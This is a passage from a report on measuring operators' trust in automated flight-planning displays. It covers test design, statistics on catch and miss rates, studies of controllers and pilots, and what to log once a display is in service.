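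No single test can be both realistic and precise, so it makes sense to run two. In the first, failures are frequent and each operator tries both displays. This shows which display makes errors easier to recognise when people are looking for them. In the second, operators handle sound plans for hours or days and then meet a failure without warning. Only this first failure counts, because operators behave differently after it.

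The second test can't distinguish a catch rate of 65% from one of 75%, but it can detect a large drop. Suppose operators catch 75% of wrong plans in the first test, and only 18 of 60 operators catch the surprise failure in the second. The true rate in the second test is then probably between about 20% and 43%, so the developers should not expect the first test's result to hold in routine work.

Even if none of 60 operators misses the failure in the second test, the true miss rate could still be nearly 5%. At a rate of 5%, there is about a one in twenty chance that all 60 would catch it. When no operator misses the failure, a quick estimate of the upper limit on the miss rate is 3 divided by the number of operators. Bringing the limit down to 1% therefore takes about 300 operators without a miss. With only ten, the exact limit is 26%.

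Even the realistic test will measure the rejection of sound plans quite precisely, because sixty operators who each handle 200 sound plans make 12,000 decisions. Testers should report the rates of both disuse and misuse with their margins of error. Otherwise, a reader may assume that the very rough figure for misuse is as reliable as the precise one for disuse.

### Trained operators, long shifts and several aircraft

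Most experiments on transparency displays used students. Professionals know what a good plan looks like, which can change what they gain from a display.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while they watched two software agents control simulated traffic. Hawk followed rules and worked out only its next instruction, while Falcon optimised the routes of many aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other traffic that the agent treated as relevant, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes.

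The controllers used the display to find fault with the agents' reasons. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. A student would probably have accepted the reason, because it sounds sensible and only experience shows that 12 knots is too little to matter. The controllers liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret".

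The controllers also trusted an agent less when it kept making the same poor choice, and they could distrust an agent whose control was safe but fell short of their professional standards. A tester who counts every safe plan as sound will therefore record disuse when a controller rejects a safe but poor one. It is better to have experts sort the plans beforehand as good, safe but poor, or unsafe, and to report the rejection rate for each group.

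These were early sessions meant to improve the design, and Procter and colleagues report no acceptance or rejection rates. The controllers were there to comment on the agents, so they had a strong incentive to study the display. The results show that experts can spot a bad reason on such a display, but not how often they would during a busy shift.

Air traffic controllers already have habits for dealing with imperfect tools. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two British operations rooms and interviewed the staff. Controllers learned from colleagues which unusual cases called for checking a tool, and they compared one tool with another when in doubt. They are trained never to base a decision on tools alone. A fair test should give operators enough time with the planner to learn its weak points in the same way, and keep their usual sources of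 information available so that they can cross-check as they would at work.

Experienced operators may also be less likely to let one aircraft's errors lower their trust in the others. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment by Lyons and others in which 13 fighter pilots monitored four simulated uncrewed aircraft at a time. In four of the six scenarios, one aircraft made errors. Earlier laboratory studies had found that one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in the reliable ones beside it. The pilots' trust in the reliable aircraft did not fall significantly, but a modest drop could have gone undetected with only 13 pilots, and Lyons called for replication.

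A test with several aircraft should record which aircraft each rejection concerns. Some failures should occur while another aircraft also needs attention, since an operator who catches every wrong plan in a quiet moment may miss most of them with four plans waiting. Half the operators should face the surprise failure in the first hour of a shift and half in the last, so that testers can see whether a long run of sound plans, or tiredness, makes operators less likely to catch it.

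### Measuring trust in flight

Simulators leave out real danger, so a few groups have measured trust in flight. The best-known effort is Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the programme's aim as building trust in autonomy for air combat, starting with dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft).

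Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots carry out another task while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in live dogfight exercises. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working. They deferred judging whether each pilot's trust was appropriate, too high or too low, which would require knowing whether the agent was right at each recorded moment. Without that information, the recordings would not distinguish a well-calibrated pilot who disengages the agent just before it makes a mistake from a poorly calibrated one who disengages it during a sound manoeuvre.

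*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by the DARPA programme, tested a system that guides pilots' attention between the autonomy and their other work. During live manoeuvres, pilots flew with agents that only appeared to be in control. With the system, pilots performed better, trusted the agents more and had a lower workload. The higher trust was an improvement only if the agents were reliable enough to justify it.

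Making a display readable can also make it less accurate. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a virtual-reality prototype for dogfights that showed pilots the autonomy's assessment of whether it was winning or losing, its estimated chance of winning within 30 seconds, and a warning of sharp turns to come. Pilots found the winning-or-losing assessment useful, but it changed several times a second, too fast to read, so the designers had to slow the display down. A slowed display is always slightly out of date, and developers should include the delay when they compare the display with the log.

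Takeovers do not always indicate distrust, as civil flight tests have shown. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews some 200 hours of tests of a small aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot aboard. During take-off and landing, the test pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autonomy. In cruise, the crew's trust grew slowly as the software kept flying more precisely than the pilot did. On the ground, however, the pilot sometimes took over only because the software taxied too gently for his or her taste, and a count of takeovers would have recorded that impatience as distrust.

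Two pilots and three engineers estimated the trust levels in that study afterwards from videos and flight data, and may have adjusted their memories to fit what they saw. Both live dogfight experiments and some of the civil flights had pilots aboard, who could feel the aircraft lurch and would be in any crash. A remote operator doesn't feel the motion or face that danger, and may be slower to intervene.

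Developers can test the display during ordinary flights by having the planner make proposals that are not carried out. The operator accepts or rejects each one on the display while the crew flies by its normal procedures. The trial includes real weather, radio traffic and boredom, and developers can safely insert wrong plans, even dangerous ones, because the aircraft will not follow them. However, operators may take less care if they know their decisions won't affect the flight.

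### What a questionnaire leaves open

Many new systems get much less testing. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026) describes using an AI model that interprets text and images to help an operator run a simulated drone mission after a disaster. Seven people did the task with and without the AI, in sessions with about five minutes of actual work.

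Participants rated their trust in the AI at 4.64 out of 5, based on two questions about whether it felt reliable and behaved predictably. Their ratings of mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43 on a five-point scale. The paper does not describe any deliberately wrong outputs or report how often participants accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

One would expect a score of 4.64 both from people who had correctly judged a good assistant and from people who would have believed anything it told them. A five-minute test without a known error can't distinguish between these groups. Even if each of the seven people had met one wrong output and caught it, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 35%.

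Saha and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and advise caution. Their questions show that people found the assistant pleasant to use. The most useful addition would be to show participants a few wrong outputs, such as a report that places a casualty in the wrong sector, and record what each participant did next. Saha and colleagues had not yet built the part of the design that would check missions against safety limits and airspace restrictions, so the operator would have been the main safeguard against such an error.

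### What to log in service

Even a good test covers only the errors that the testers thought of. After the display enters service, the operating organisation can look for the rest in its own records, if it keeps the right ones:

- the plan, its inputs and their times, and the version of the software
- what was on the display when the operator decided
- the operator's response, how long it took, and any changes to the plan
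- which details the operator opened and which other sources he or she consulted
- how many other aircraft and plans were waiting
- what happened afterwards, and a later judgement of whether the plan was sound

Ranes and colleagues recommend measuring five behaviours: following the automation's recommendations, choosing to hand it a task, overriding it, leaving it in control, and the time taken to respond to it. None of these is good or bad by itself. The aviators in their study used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. They may have failed to adjust to the difference, or the five-minute trials may have been too short for them to notice it.

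Some patterns deserve a closer look, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Pattern in the log | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts plans faster than anyone could read the reasons | Overtrust | Already knew the situation |
| Accepts plans with and without warnings equally often and equally fast | Overtrust | Most of the warnings are false |
| Stops consulting other sources after months without an error | Overtrust | The display now shows the same information |
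| Often overrides plans that later prove sound | Disuse | Knew something the planner did not |
| Still flies by hand long after developers fixed a fault | Disuse | Nobody told the operator about the fix |

To tell a problem from its innocent explanation, the organisation has to find out which plans were wrong, but random checks will find very few of them. Suppose 20 operators each handle 40 plans a day for 250 days a year, and one plan in 10,000 is wrong. That makes 200,000 plans a year, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers who checked a random 1% would read 2,000 plans and probably find none of the 20.

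Software can narrow the search by rerunning every plan with the information that arrived later. If the planner would have kept the aircraft on course for Norfield with the 13:50 report, reviewers should look at that diversion. They should then judge the operator by what he or she could have known at 14:00, so accepting the diversion was a mistake if the report was already available, but not if it arrived at 14:20. The outcome is a poor guide, since an unnecessary diversion usually ends in a safe landing.

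The same replay should cover plans that operators rejected. Otherwise the organisation will miss the sound plans among them and learn only about accepted plans that went wrong. Operators will then appear too trusting in its records, even if their main fault is disuse.

Surprise failures in routine simulator training can fill some of the gaps. If 100 operators each face one surprise failure in each of four sessions a year, the organisation collects 400 responses. After the adjustment for repeated responses from the same people used in the table of sample sizes, these are equivalent to about 250 independent responses, enough to estimate a correct rejection rate of 70% to within about 6 percentage points. If every session includes a failure, operators will soon expect one, so some sessions should have none.

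If managers use the log to reward operators for opening the reasons for a plan, operators will open them without reading them. Reviewers will learn more by asking operators why they rejected a plan, and the answers may also reveal unnoticed errors in the planner.

Every update to the planner makes part of this record outdated. An operator who has learned over two years that the planner handles hilltop airports badly will keep rejecting sound plans there after the developers fix the fault, and will have no reason to suspect a new fault elsewhere. After each update, the developers should compare the display with the log again, insert both old and new kinds of error, and tell operators which of the planner's weaknesses have changed.
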